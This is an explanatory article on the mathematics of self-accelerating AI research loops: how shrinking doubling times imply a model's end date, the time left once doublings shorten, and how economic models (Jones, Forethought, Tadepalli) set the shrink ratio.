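# Shrinking Doubling Times in AI Research and the Time Left Before a Model's End Date

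## What is a self-accelerating research loop, and why can its model have an end date?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the research that goes into building better AI systems. If they come to do much more of it, each improvement could make the next one arrive sooner. This process is a self-accelerating research loop. Researchers have modelled it with equations since the 1980s, and in some of those equations the quantity that represents AI capability reaches infinity on a specific date, which is the model's end date.

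In a self-accelerating research loop, an AI system does some AI research, the research produces a better system, and the better system does the next round of research faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. He uses the common name, recursive self-improvement, and includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. His examples of partial automation so far include AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code of new AI systems.

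A research loop does not necessarily accelerate. Each system may be better than the last, but the next improvement may be so much harder to find that it takes just as long, or longer. To tell whether a loop is accelerating, one has to choose a countable measure of progress and time how quickly it increases.

### Doublings, and a sum that stays below 24 months

The capability level (A) is the quantity that a model tracks. It might be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI system gets out of a fixed amount of computation, or computing power per dollar. Ord points out that intelligence itself is very hard to measure, so much recent work uses efficiency instead. He adds that such models, strictly speaking, describe an explosion of AI labour. He treats them as something of a lower bound, because an AI system could also do research that makes its successor more intelligent.

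The doubling time is the calendar time A takes to double. Under exponential growth, it stays constant because A grows at a rate proportional to its current level (dA/dt = kA, where k is a constant). Growth is super-exponential when the doubling time keeps falling.

In one imaginary research programme, every doubling takes 12 months. In a second, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before it, so the next two take 6 and 3 months.

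| Doublings completed | Capability, relative to the start | Time elapsed, constant doublings | Length of latest doubling, halving series | Time elapsed, halving series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 | 24 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 8 | 36 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 16 | 48 months | 1.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 5 | 32 | 60 months | 0.75 months | 23.25 months |
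| 10 | 1,024 | 10 years | 17 hours | 17 hours short of 24 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20 years | 1 minute | 1 minute short of 24 months |

The last column never reaches 24 months, because each doubling takes exactly half of the remaining time. The first takes 12 of the 24 months, the second takes 6 of the remaining 12, and the third takes 3 of the remaining 6. Some time is always left for another doubling. After n doublings, the total is 24 − 24/2ⁿ months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 24 months, and at 24 months A has no finite value. This is the end date (t*) of the halving series. The constant series has no end date, because it eventually passes any given level but always takes longer to reach a higher one.

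The equation dA/dt = kA² produces the halving series. When the level A doubles, its growth rate quadruples. Each doubling requires twice the gain of the one before but happens at four times the speed, so it takes half as long.

The shrink ratio (q) is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the one before it. It is 1 in the constant series and ½ in the halving series. Its value depends on how progress is measured. If A follows the smooth curve of dA/dt = kA², someone who measures the same progress by A² will record twice as many doublings, each about 0.71 times as long as the one before, but will find the same end date. We can therefore learn little from a report that doublings are shrinking by half unless we know what is doubling.

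Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee an end date. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, with the n-th taking 12/n months, each is shorter than the last, but their total still grows without limit. It passes three years at the 11th doubling and five years at the 83rd. The ratio of each doubling time to the one before it rises towards 1, starting with ½, ⅔ and ¾. If that ratio instead stayed fixed below 1, there would be an end date. Ord makes the equivalent point with the equation dA/dt = A log(A), whose solution grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite time. He argues that the usual models leave out this middle case because they set the rate of growth proportional to A raised to some power. Under such a power law, any growth faster than exponential has an end date, so an end date derived from one of these models is partly an assumption.

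### Good, Solomonoff and Yudkowsky

The verbal argument is older than any of the equations. The British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would follow, with ultraintelligent machines designing all the later ones. The argument gives the order of events but not their timing, so it is compatible with doubling times that shrink, stay the same or grow.

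In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the machine learning researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) proposed a timetable for this loop. He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years and attributed the fall to the work of computer scientists. In his model, when AI systems with the same capacity as the entire human computer science community join that work, the amount of research doubles and the cost halves in two years.

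His model has two moving parts. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Money flows into artificial researchers at a constant rate R, so the community grows at the rate dc/dt = Rx. The community in turn improves computing: d(ln x)/dt = gc, where g is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, the value at which a community of constant size 1 doubles x every four years. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and gives x in terms of c. Putting that back into the first leaves a single equation:

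dc/dt = g(c² − 1)/2 + R

For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite time. R = 1 means spending enough each year to buy the equivalent of the human community at the starting price of computing. Solomonoff found that c then reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to the end date less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing.

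Solomonoff's equation tends towards the sequence of 2 years, 1 year and 6 months, though the sequence itself does not appear in his paper. Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and each doubling of the community takes half as long as the one before.

The simplest version of the sequence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for writing about the risks of AI. He posted it on 16 November 1996 to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for technologies that would transform humanity. Yudkowsky (1996) argued that computer power doubles every two years, that it doubles every two *subjective* years, as the researchers experience them, and that it therefore goes to infinity four years after computer researchers "reach human equivalence". The conclusion depends on the second step. If the researchers are computers, one that runs twice as fast does two years of thinking in one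 calendar year.

Two days later, in a post headed *Sites* (1996), Yudkowsky announced a longer version of the story, an essay called *Staring Into the Singularity*. The economist Robin Hanson quoted the passage in a debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). In that passage, human-equivalent computers double their speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and computing power becomes infinite six months later. The first three doublings take three and a half years, and all the rest fit into the last half-year. In another 1996 message, *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky started with a doubling time of 18 months and got an end date after three years. In both versions, the total time is twice the first doubling time, as it is in the series of 12, 6 and 3 months.

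Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no argument for his premise of a doubling every two subjective years. Hanson had already raised the more general worry that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take *longer* to make their next improvement. In 1998 he added some evidence, although he asked whether anyone had proper figures. He wrote that the doubling times of computer hardware had not tracked the number of people working on it over the previous half-century, and that nobody would expect twice as many researchers next year to halve the doubling time.

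This is a good objection to the particular series. It assumes two subjective years per doubling, so every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, however many came before. If later doublings take more thinking, the shrink ratio is above ½, and if the amount rises fast enough, the doubling times do not shrink at all. Yudkowsky (1998) largely conceded the point, answering that he had meant the story to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still thought the story too cautious, because it left out improvements in the quality of thought. It remains true that if each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, the series has an end date. Whether AI research behaves like that has to be measured, and the 1996 argument contained no measurements.

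### What the end date means

An end date is a property of a model's equation, and modellers typically expect that equation to stop matching reality some time before t*. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will really become infinite. The equation could fail because A may have a highest attainable level. It could also fail because of the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the loop from one system to its successor. Ord shows that a model has no end date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the table above, the tenth doubling lasts 17 hours, which is very little time to design, train and test anything.

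Solomonoff read his own result in the same way, writing that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations break down as one approaches them. His equations assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, which until then had happened only because new technologies kept replacing old ones, with transistors following vacuum tubes and integrated circuits following transistors. He estimated that machines equal to the whole computer science community would cost 100 million dollars in 2025, and that spending ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. But he thought infinity was "a bit high" and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years instead.

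In Solomonoff's equation, at this level of spending, the community reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the end date and a hundred times about six weeks before it. His forecast would still come true if the equation failed completely for the last six weeks. It would not come true if the equation failed two years before the end date, because the community would have grown only about sixfold after nine of the model's 11 years.

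Exponential growth can describe a population well for a long time, until crowding slows the growth and the curve bends into an S. Ord argues that hyperbolic growth, the kind with an end date, could also be a good description for a limited time. The hyperbolic model will probably fail at an earlier date than an exponential one would, but not necessarily at a lower level of capability, because a hyperbolic curve can cover an enormous range of A in a short time.

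In the halving series, if the shortening stops after three doublings, the model fails at 21 months, with capability at 8 times its starting level. If it stops after ten, the model fails just short of 24 months, with capability at 1,024 times its starting level. The two dates are about three months apart, but the capability levels differ by a factor of 128. An end date therefore gives a fairly good estimate of when the fast stretch must be over, provided that the shrink ratio holds until near the end. It gives almost no information about how far capability will have risen by then, because that depends on how long the equation holds.

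Once a doubling has taken less time than the one before it, anyone tracking the doublings still has to work out how much time is left before the model's end date, and how much that answer changes if the feedback is somewhat stronger or weaker than it seemed.

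## How much time is left once one doubling has been shorter than the last?

If each doubling takes a fixed fraction q (the shrink ratio) of the time the previous one took, the time left before the end date depends only on q and the length of the doubling that has just finished. The time left is nine times that length if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last (q = 0.9), and equal to it if each takes half as long (q = 0.5).

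Suppose the first doubling takes D months. The next takes qD, the one after that q²D, and so on. Write S for the length of the whole series:

S = D + qD + q²D + q³D + …

Multiplying everything by q shifts each term one place along:

qS = qD + q²D + q³D + …

The two lines differ only by the first D, so S − qS = D, which gives

S = D/(1 − q)

This step assumes that S is finite, which is true whenever q is below 1, because the first n doublings take D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) in total and qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. So a share qⁿ of the total time is left after n doublings. At q = 0.9, that is 81% after two doublings and 35% after ten.

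Nobody can see a doubling come out shorter until the second one ends, at time D + qD. What follows is another geometric series with the same ratio, starting with q²D, so

time remaining = q²D/(1 − q)

The doubling that just ended took qD, so the time remaining is q/(1 − q) times that long. The figures below are calculated from these formulas for a first doubling of 12 months.

| Shrink ratio q | Whole series | First shortened doubling | Time remaining when it ends | Time remaining as a multiple of that doubling |
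|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 240 months | 11.4 months | 217 months | 19 |
| 0.9 | 120 months | 10.8 months | 97 months | 9 |
| 0.8 | 60 months | 9.6 months | 38 months | 4 |
| 0.7 | 40 months | 8.4 months | 20 months | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 6 months | 6 months | 1 |

The multiple in the last column stays the same after every later doubling. At q = 0.9, the tenth doubling takes 4.6 months and leaves 42 months, which is still nine times as long. Someone who measures the time left in units of the latest doubling will therefore always get the same answer, even though the number of months left is falling.

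The multiple is also the number of further doublings that would fit into the remaining time if doubling times stopped shrinking immediately. At q = 0.9, nine more doublings of 10.8 months each would fill the 97 months and raise capability 512-fold. At q = 0.5, only one more doubling would fit.

### Two series that start at 4.5 months

In the working paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group of academics and AI company researchers, found that nine doublings in the quality of AI software take about 17 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, extended the sum to infinitely many doublings and got 19.0 months.

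In this series, the first shortened doubling takes 3.4 months and ends 7.9 months after the start, which leaves 11.1 months before the model's end date. If a safeguard takes a year to put in place, its builders would have to begin before they had seen any doubling get shorter to finish by then.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, drew on a forecast with a similar rule. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* gave substantial weight to a case where "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". The quantity that doubles is the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The central estimate of the first doubling time was again 4.5 months.

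In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal calculated that this rule puts the end date 4.5/0.1 = 45 months after the start. When the first shortened doubling ends, 36 months remain, compared with 11 in the series that Chan and colleagues used. The two series don't contradict each other, because software quality and time horizon are different quantities. But they begin with the same doubling time, so the whole gap comes from q. According to titotal, the forecasters never explained why they chose 10%, and the original simulation treated it as certain.

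titotal also objected that the end date does not depend on the starting capability. With the same first doubling time and the same 10%, a time horizon that starts at a nanosecond will pass a trillion years before the 45 months are up. It is true that only D and q enter the formula. However, the example lowers the starting level and keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months, which puts it on a different curve. The forecast started from a time horizon of 15 minutes. Going back along its own curve to 15 nanoseconds means undoing about 36 doublings, each longer than the one after it, and the earliest of them would take about 16 years. The level and the doubling time have to come from the same moment.

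The term "doubling time" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the time a doubling actually took or the time it would take if growth continued at its present rate. The two differ in an accelerating series because the rate rises during the doubling. Li and colleagues worked through both readings of the 4.5 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the end date comes at 19.0 months. If 4.5 months describes only the growth rate at the start, the first doubling takes 3.94 months on a smooth curve, and the end date comes at 16.65 months. The formula D/(1 − q) applies to completed doublings. For a doubling time calculated from the current growth rate, the divisor is ln(1/q) instead of 1 − q.

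### An estimate from two measured doublings

An observer will usually not know q in advance, but can time two consecutive doublings. If they took d₁ and then d₂, the shrink ratio is d₂/d₁. Putting that into q/(1 − q) and multiplying by d₂ gives

time remaining = d₂²/(d₁ − d₂)

Suppose one doubling took 120 days and the next took 105, a ratio of 0.875. If that ratio holds, the time remaining is 105²/(120 − 105) = 735 days, or about two years, which is seven times the latest doubling. The next doubling should take 105²/120, or about 92 days, so the observer can start checking the estimate in about three months.

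*Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* (Sornette, 1998) uses the same calculation in physics, for events that come at shrinking intervals as a system approaches failure. Three successive dates determine when an exact geometric series ends. The starting point of the count doesn't matter, because the calculation depends only on the intervals. In the example, the doublings begin and end on days 0, 120 and 225, and the end date is day 960.

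*The US 2000-2002 Market Descent* (2002) applied the formula to a series of sharp lows in the US stock market. The result was compatible with a critical date of 9 August 2000, give or take five days, which had come from fitting a complete curve. This is a modest success, but it is little evidence of how well the method forecasts, because the date had already passed and the curve and the lows came from the same market record.

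### Calendar time and capability come apart

The time left is 6 months at q = 0.5 and 97 months at q = 0.9. Both periods contain infinitely many doublings, but the doublings are spread differently over them.

In any one series, each halving of the time remaining contains the same number of doublings. Call that number m. Since each doubling multiplies the time remaining by q, m is the power for which qᵐ = ½, or m = ln 2/ln(1/q). On a smooth curve, capability at time t after the start of the series is then

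A(t) = A₀(1 − t/t*)⁻ᵐ

where A₀ is the starting level and t* is the end date, counted from the start. titotal derived an equivalent formula for the *AI 2027* forecast, where m is 6.6. For dates after t* the bracket is negative, and for the year 2030 titotal got a complex number in place of a time horizon.

The next table starts at the end of the first shortened doubling, again with D = 12 months. The figures are calculated, and fractions of a doubling refer to the smooth curve.

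| Shrink ratio q | First half of the time remaining | Doublings in that half | Rise in capability in that half | Time until capability has risen 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 108 months | 13.5 | about 11,700-fold | 87 months |
| 0.9 | 49 months | 6.6 | 96-fold | 63 months |
| 0.8 | 19 months | 3.1 | 8.6-fold | 34 months |
| 0.7 | 10 months | 1.9 | 3.8-fold | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 1 | 2-fold | 4 hours short of 6 months |

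At q = 0.5, as in the earlier halving series, almost all the doublings happen close to the end date, so that date is a good enough estimate of when a very high level will be reached.

With weak feedback, the end date is a poor guide to when a particular level of capability will arrive. At q = 0.95, a thousandfold rise, or about ten doublings, takes 87 months and is complete more than ten years before the end date. Ten doublings would have taken 114 months if they had stopped shortening at 11.4 months each, so the continued acceleration saves only 27 months. For anyone interested in a particular level of capability, the time to that level is therefore more useful than the time to the end date. If the level is n doublings away, the time to reach it is the time remaining before the end date multiplied by 1 − qⁿ.

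### When the estimate holds

All these results assume that q stays constant. If q changes, the two-doubling formula can predict an end date for a series that has none, such as 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. For this series, the formula gives 6 months remaining after the second doubling, 8 after the third, then 9 and 9.6. The estimate keeps rising towards 12 months but never reaches it, so an observer five years into the series would still expect the end date within a year.

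The ratio must also compare consecutive doublings. Suppose that a system's capability squares once a year, going from 2 to 4, then to 16, then to 256. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then to 3. This growth has no end date, because each generation still takes a year, and Ord's condition for an end date is that the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Treating the yearly averages as consecutive doubling times would wrongly give a halving series with an end date at 24 months. A list of average doubling times, one per year or one per generation of models, is therefore not enough to calculate q.

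Both doubling times also have to be measured exactly, because the formula divides by the difference between them. If the 105-day doubling had really taken 110 days, the estimate would be 1,210 days instead of 735.

Even with exact measurements, the end date is uncertain if progress comes at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues replaced the fixed timetable with improvements that come at random times, and more often as capability grows. If each improvement doubles capability and the other numbers match those of Chan and colleagues, the average time to the end date is still 19 months, but the middle 90% of outcomes run from 9.7 to 31.9 months. If each improvement adds only 1%, the range narrows to between 15.5 and 17.9 months. In both cases, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left, so they suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. With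 improvements that double capability, a 12-month response has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it starts while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The series of Chan and colleagues starts below that, at 4.5 months. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, since nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is.

Finally, the loop itself has to be shortening the doublings. The formula gives the same answer whatever the cause, but we have reason to expect a constant ratio only if the cause keeps operating. Doublings of time horizons in particular could be getting shorter for other reasons. *AI 2027* argued that, for humans, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers a related explanation for software tasks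 whose results are easy to check. An AI system that can keep noticing and correcting its own mistakes can work on such a task for as long as it takes, so beyond some point each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Doublings could shorten in this way even if research did not speed up.

Other causes of a shorter doubling time would be temporary. titotal points out that if developers release models sooner after training than they used to, progress dated by release will look faster than it was. In a passage titotal quotes, METR allowed that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 might be a one-time gain from training models to carry out tasks as agents. Suppose such a gain cut the doubling time from 120 days to 105, and it then stayed there. The two-doubling formula would still give 735 days to the end date. In those 735 days capability would double seven more times, a 128-fold rise,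 and the next doubling would take another 105 days.

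## What determines how much each doubling shrinks?

The shrink ratio depends on how strongly the growth rate responds to the level of capability already reached. Most models of AI research express this response as a power law:

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

Here k is a constant, ^ marks a power, and ε is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^ε. Growth is exponential when ε = 0 and follows the halving series when ε = 1. At ε = 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 32%.

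### A constant exponent gives a constant ratio

To solve the equation, put everything that involves A on one side and integrate from the starting level A₀:

A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε) = εkt

When ε is positive, A^(−ε) shrinks towards zero as A grows. The left side therefore never rises above A₀^(−ε), while the right side keeps growing with time. The two sides can stay equal only until

t* = 1/(εkA₀^ε)

which is the end date. Before then,

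A(t) = A₀(1 − t/t*)^(−1/ε)

At ε = 1, A is proportional to 1/(t* − t), which is an ordinary hyperbola. For other positive values of ε, A is proportional to 1/(t* − t) raised to the power 1/ε, so m in the smooth-curve formula given earlier is 1/ε. Ord calls all of these curves hyperbolas.

The integrated equation also gives the length of each doubling. Going from any level A to 2A takes

(1 − 2^(−ε))/(εkA^ε)

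From one doubling to the next, only A^ε changes, and it grows by a factor of 2^ε. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, whatever the level. The doublings form an exact geometric series, with

q = 2^(−ε)

The current doubling time, meaning ln 2 divided by the present growth rate, has to be divided by ln(1/q) to give the time remaining. Since ln(1/q) is now ε ln 2,

time remaining = current doubling time/(ε ln 2)

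With a current doubling time of six months and ε = 0.4, the end date is 21.6 months away, and the next doubling will take 5.2 months.

If ε is negative, q is above 1 and the doublings get longer. We can't tell from the power law alone which case applies to AI research, so we need a model of what speeds research up and what slows it down.

### More researchers against harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones proposed such a model in 1995, for technology in general:

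dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The parallel-effort exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work at once. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^λ. This doubles the rate at λ = 1 but raises it by only 41% at λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

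The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones, which economists call "fishing out". For a team of fixed size, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before, or 52% longer if β = 0.6.

With a fixed team, ε is −β, so the model produces neither an end date nor exponential growth. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to population growth, which technology had made possible.

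AI could make research labour grow much faster. Suppose that AI does all the research. The available labour is then the computing power devoted to it (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the software (A), so L = CA. Ord puts this into Jones's equation and gets

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, the feedback exponent is

ε = λ − β

and the shrink ratio is 2^β/2^λ. Each doubling of A makes the next one 2^β times as hard, but it also doubles the workforce, which then works 2^λ times as fast. The doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β.

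*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the same contest with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the second doubling needs three papers, they finish it in 1.5 months instead of 2, so q = 0.75 and the end date comes 8 months after the start. If it needs six papers, they take 3 months, and each later doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

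All of this assumes that computing power, C, is fixed. If C also grows, doublings can shorten for a while even when ε is negative. They then settle at a constant length that depends on how fast C grows. This acceleration would depend on new hardware from outside the loop.

### Two numbers, and only one of them shows in the trend

Forethought summarises the contest in one number, the returns to research effort (r), which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. It follows from Jones's exponents. Under his equation, the growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β). If that rate is steady while the number of researchers grows exponentially, the rise in L^λ must exactly cancel the rise in A^β. A then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of L. Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as L in this situation, so r = λ/β. Substituting β = λ/r into the feedback exponent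 gives

ε = λ(1 − 1/r)

(Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + ε, so his r and this one are different numbers.)

The table gives the shrink ratio for several values of r, calculated from this formula.

| Returns to research effort r | Shrink ratio q if λ = 1 | Shrink ratio q if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
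| 3 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| without limit | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The doublings shrink if and only if r is above 1. How fast they shrink depends on both r and λ, so r = 1.5 with much duplication (a low λ) can give the same ratio as r = 1.2 with none. For a given r and current doubling time, halving λ halves ε and so doubles the time remaining.

The bottom row shows the case where ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). With λ = 1, this gives the series of 2 years, 1 year and 6 months that Yudkowsky posted in 1996. Any duplication of work or rise in difficulty puts q above ½, so the halving series is the fastest possible in this model.

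Past growth can determine r without determining λ. If research effort doubled every 18 months for a decade while efficiency doubled every 12, then r is 1.5, which fits both λ = 1 with β = 0.67 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.33. If AI took over the research today and the current doubling time were 6 months, the end date would be 26 months away in the first case and 52 months away in the second. Telling the two apart would require data from a period when research effort changed abruptly, because doubling the researchers immediately multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ.

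How much each doubling shrinks depends on λ as well as r. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. That ratio assumes r = 3 and λ = 1, and Forethought notes that its graph of these cases ignores duplicated work. With λ = 0.5, the same r would give doublings of 24, 19, 15 and 12 days, and the end date would move from day 82 to day 147.

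### When AI does only part of the research

So far AI has done either none of the research or all of it. A common way to model the cases in between is the Cobb–Douglas form, in which research output is H^(1−f) × (CA)^f. H is human labour, and f is AI's share. If AI labour increases by 1%, research output increases by f%. Using this output in place of L in Jones's equation, with human labour and computing power fixed, gives

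ε = fλ − β

Doubling times start to shrink only when f exceeds β/λ, which equals 1/r. With λ = 1 and β = 0.6, r is about 1.67 and the threshold is 0.6.

| AI's share of research f | Feedback exponent ε | Shrink ratio q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.07 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.76 |

AI could therefore do half of the research without the feedback loop sustaining any acceleration. Above the threshold share, q keeps falling as long as automation advances. Extrapolating from the first shortened doubling is therefore unreliable, because the feedback is weakest at that point.

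Suppose one doubling takes 12 months and the next, with f = 0.7, takes 11.2. The formula for two measured doublings puts the end date 156 months away. But if f then rises to 0.8 for the next doubling, 0.9 for the one after, and 1 from then on, the next three doublings take 9.7, 7.9 and 6.0 months, and the end date is only 42 months away. The extrapolation overstated the time left almost fourfold, although both doublings were measured exactly. The true date would be even closer if research also sped up abruptly each time AI took on more of the work.

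Such a jump can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it can shorten a doubling while f is still below 1/r. A single shortened doubling is therefore not enough to show that f has passed 1/r. Suppose AI labour amounts to 32 times human labour, and AI's share, f, rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Both values are well below the threshold 1/r, which is 0.6, but research output immediately rises by 41%. After a doubling of 12 months, the next takes 10.1 months, and the formula gives an end date 53 months away. If the share then stays at 0.4, the next two doublings take 11.6 and 13.3 months, and there is no end date.

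These calculations keep f constant from one step of automation to the next, but in reality it could drift. For this reason, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do not assume constant exponents in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and they warn that self-sustaining acceleration at one point in time does not imply that it will last. One cause of drift is that AI may be able to do only some research tasks, however much AI labour there is.

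### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Jones's equation measures research labour as a single quantity. When A stands for efficiency, the loop works by running more copies of an AI system that is no cleverer than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this treats enough weak researchers as equal to any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, since the students might tidy data faster than Radford but would not necessarily have his ideas.

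Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. A number σ between 0 and 1 measures how much the surplus helps. At 0 it doesn't help at all, and at 1 the model becomes Cobb–Douglas.

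If efficiency improves and capability does not, the tasks that still need humans increasingly limit research output. With Tadepalli's central value, σ = 0.61, and AI able to do 90% of the tasks, a 1% increase in AI labour raises research output by 0.89% when AI labour is ten times human labour, so f is in effect 0.89. At a hundred times human labour f is 0.66, and at a thousand times it is 0.31. With λ = 1 and β = 0.6 as before, each doubling would take less time than the last until AI labour passed about 150 times human labour, and more time after that. No amount of AI labour could raise research output above about 370 times what the humans would produce alone.

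Gains in capability without gains in efficiency also fail to shrink doubling times. Each newly automated task draws on the same stock of computing power, leaving less for the others. The number of automated researchers stays fixed, and a fixed workforce cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

The model therefore has two conditions where Jones's has one. Let A now stand for the general level of AI technology. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. Tadepalli then defines

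efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Both have to be above 1 for a lasting acceleration, and the smaller one sets the eventual pace, however large the other is. The efficiency returns are the same quantity as r, but applied to the computing power needed to run AI systems instead of to train them. When they are the smaller of the two, the doubling times for efficiency eventually shrink by the ratio already derived, with ε = λ(1 − 1/r). The objection therefore leaves that formula intact but adds a second condition that AI research has to meet before the formula applies.

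Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, which would make efficiency the bottleneck. A value of 1.07 gives a shrink ratio of 0.96 if λ = 1, or a ratio closer to 1 if researchers duplicate work.

The capability estimate needs strong assumptions because nobody has a complete list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon and assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. In this model, task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of length reduces the share of tasks above that length by the same proportion. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do. But length is a crude measure of difficulty. Choosing which experiment to run may take a researcher ten minutes, and this method would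 count that choice as automated long ago.

The students-and-Radford problem also remains within each task, as Tadepalli acknowledges. If a new AI model writes better code at the same cost, the calculation counts this as an efficiency gain, equivalent to writing more code of the old quality. That equivalence is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The calculation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training, so a shortage for either use could stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold.

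### Several loops at once

Better software can speed up research in ways other than enlarging the workforce. It might earn money that pays for more computing power, or help engineers design better chips. A feedback loop too weak to sustain an acceleration alone may sustain one when combined with others.

To combine the loops, Cunningham and colleagues take, for each link, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. They multiply these numbers along each loop, then add the products for all the loops that lead from A back to dA/dt. The growth rate rises with A if the sum is above 1, and ε is the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.

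For example, with λ = 1 and β = 1.1, the direct effect of A on its own growth contributes 1 − β = −0.1, and the larger AI workforce contributes 1. The sum is 0.9, so each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. If every 1% rise in A also brings in enough revenue to buy 0.2% more computing power, this third loop adds 0.2 and raises the sum to 1.1. Each doubling is then about 7% shorter than the last. This holds exactly only if the money turns into working machines immediately.

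In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) generalise Jones's model to a network of research fields. Research and automation in one field make research in the others more productive, and higher economic output funds more research in all of them. They find that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

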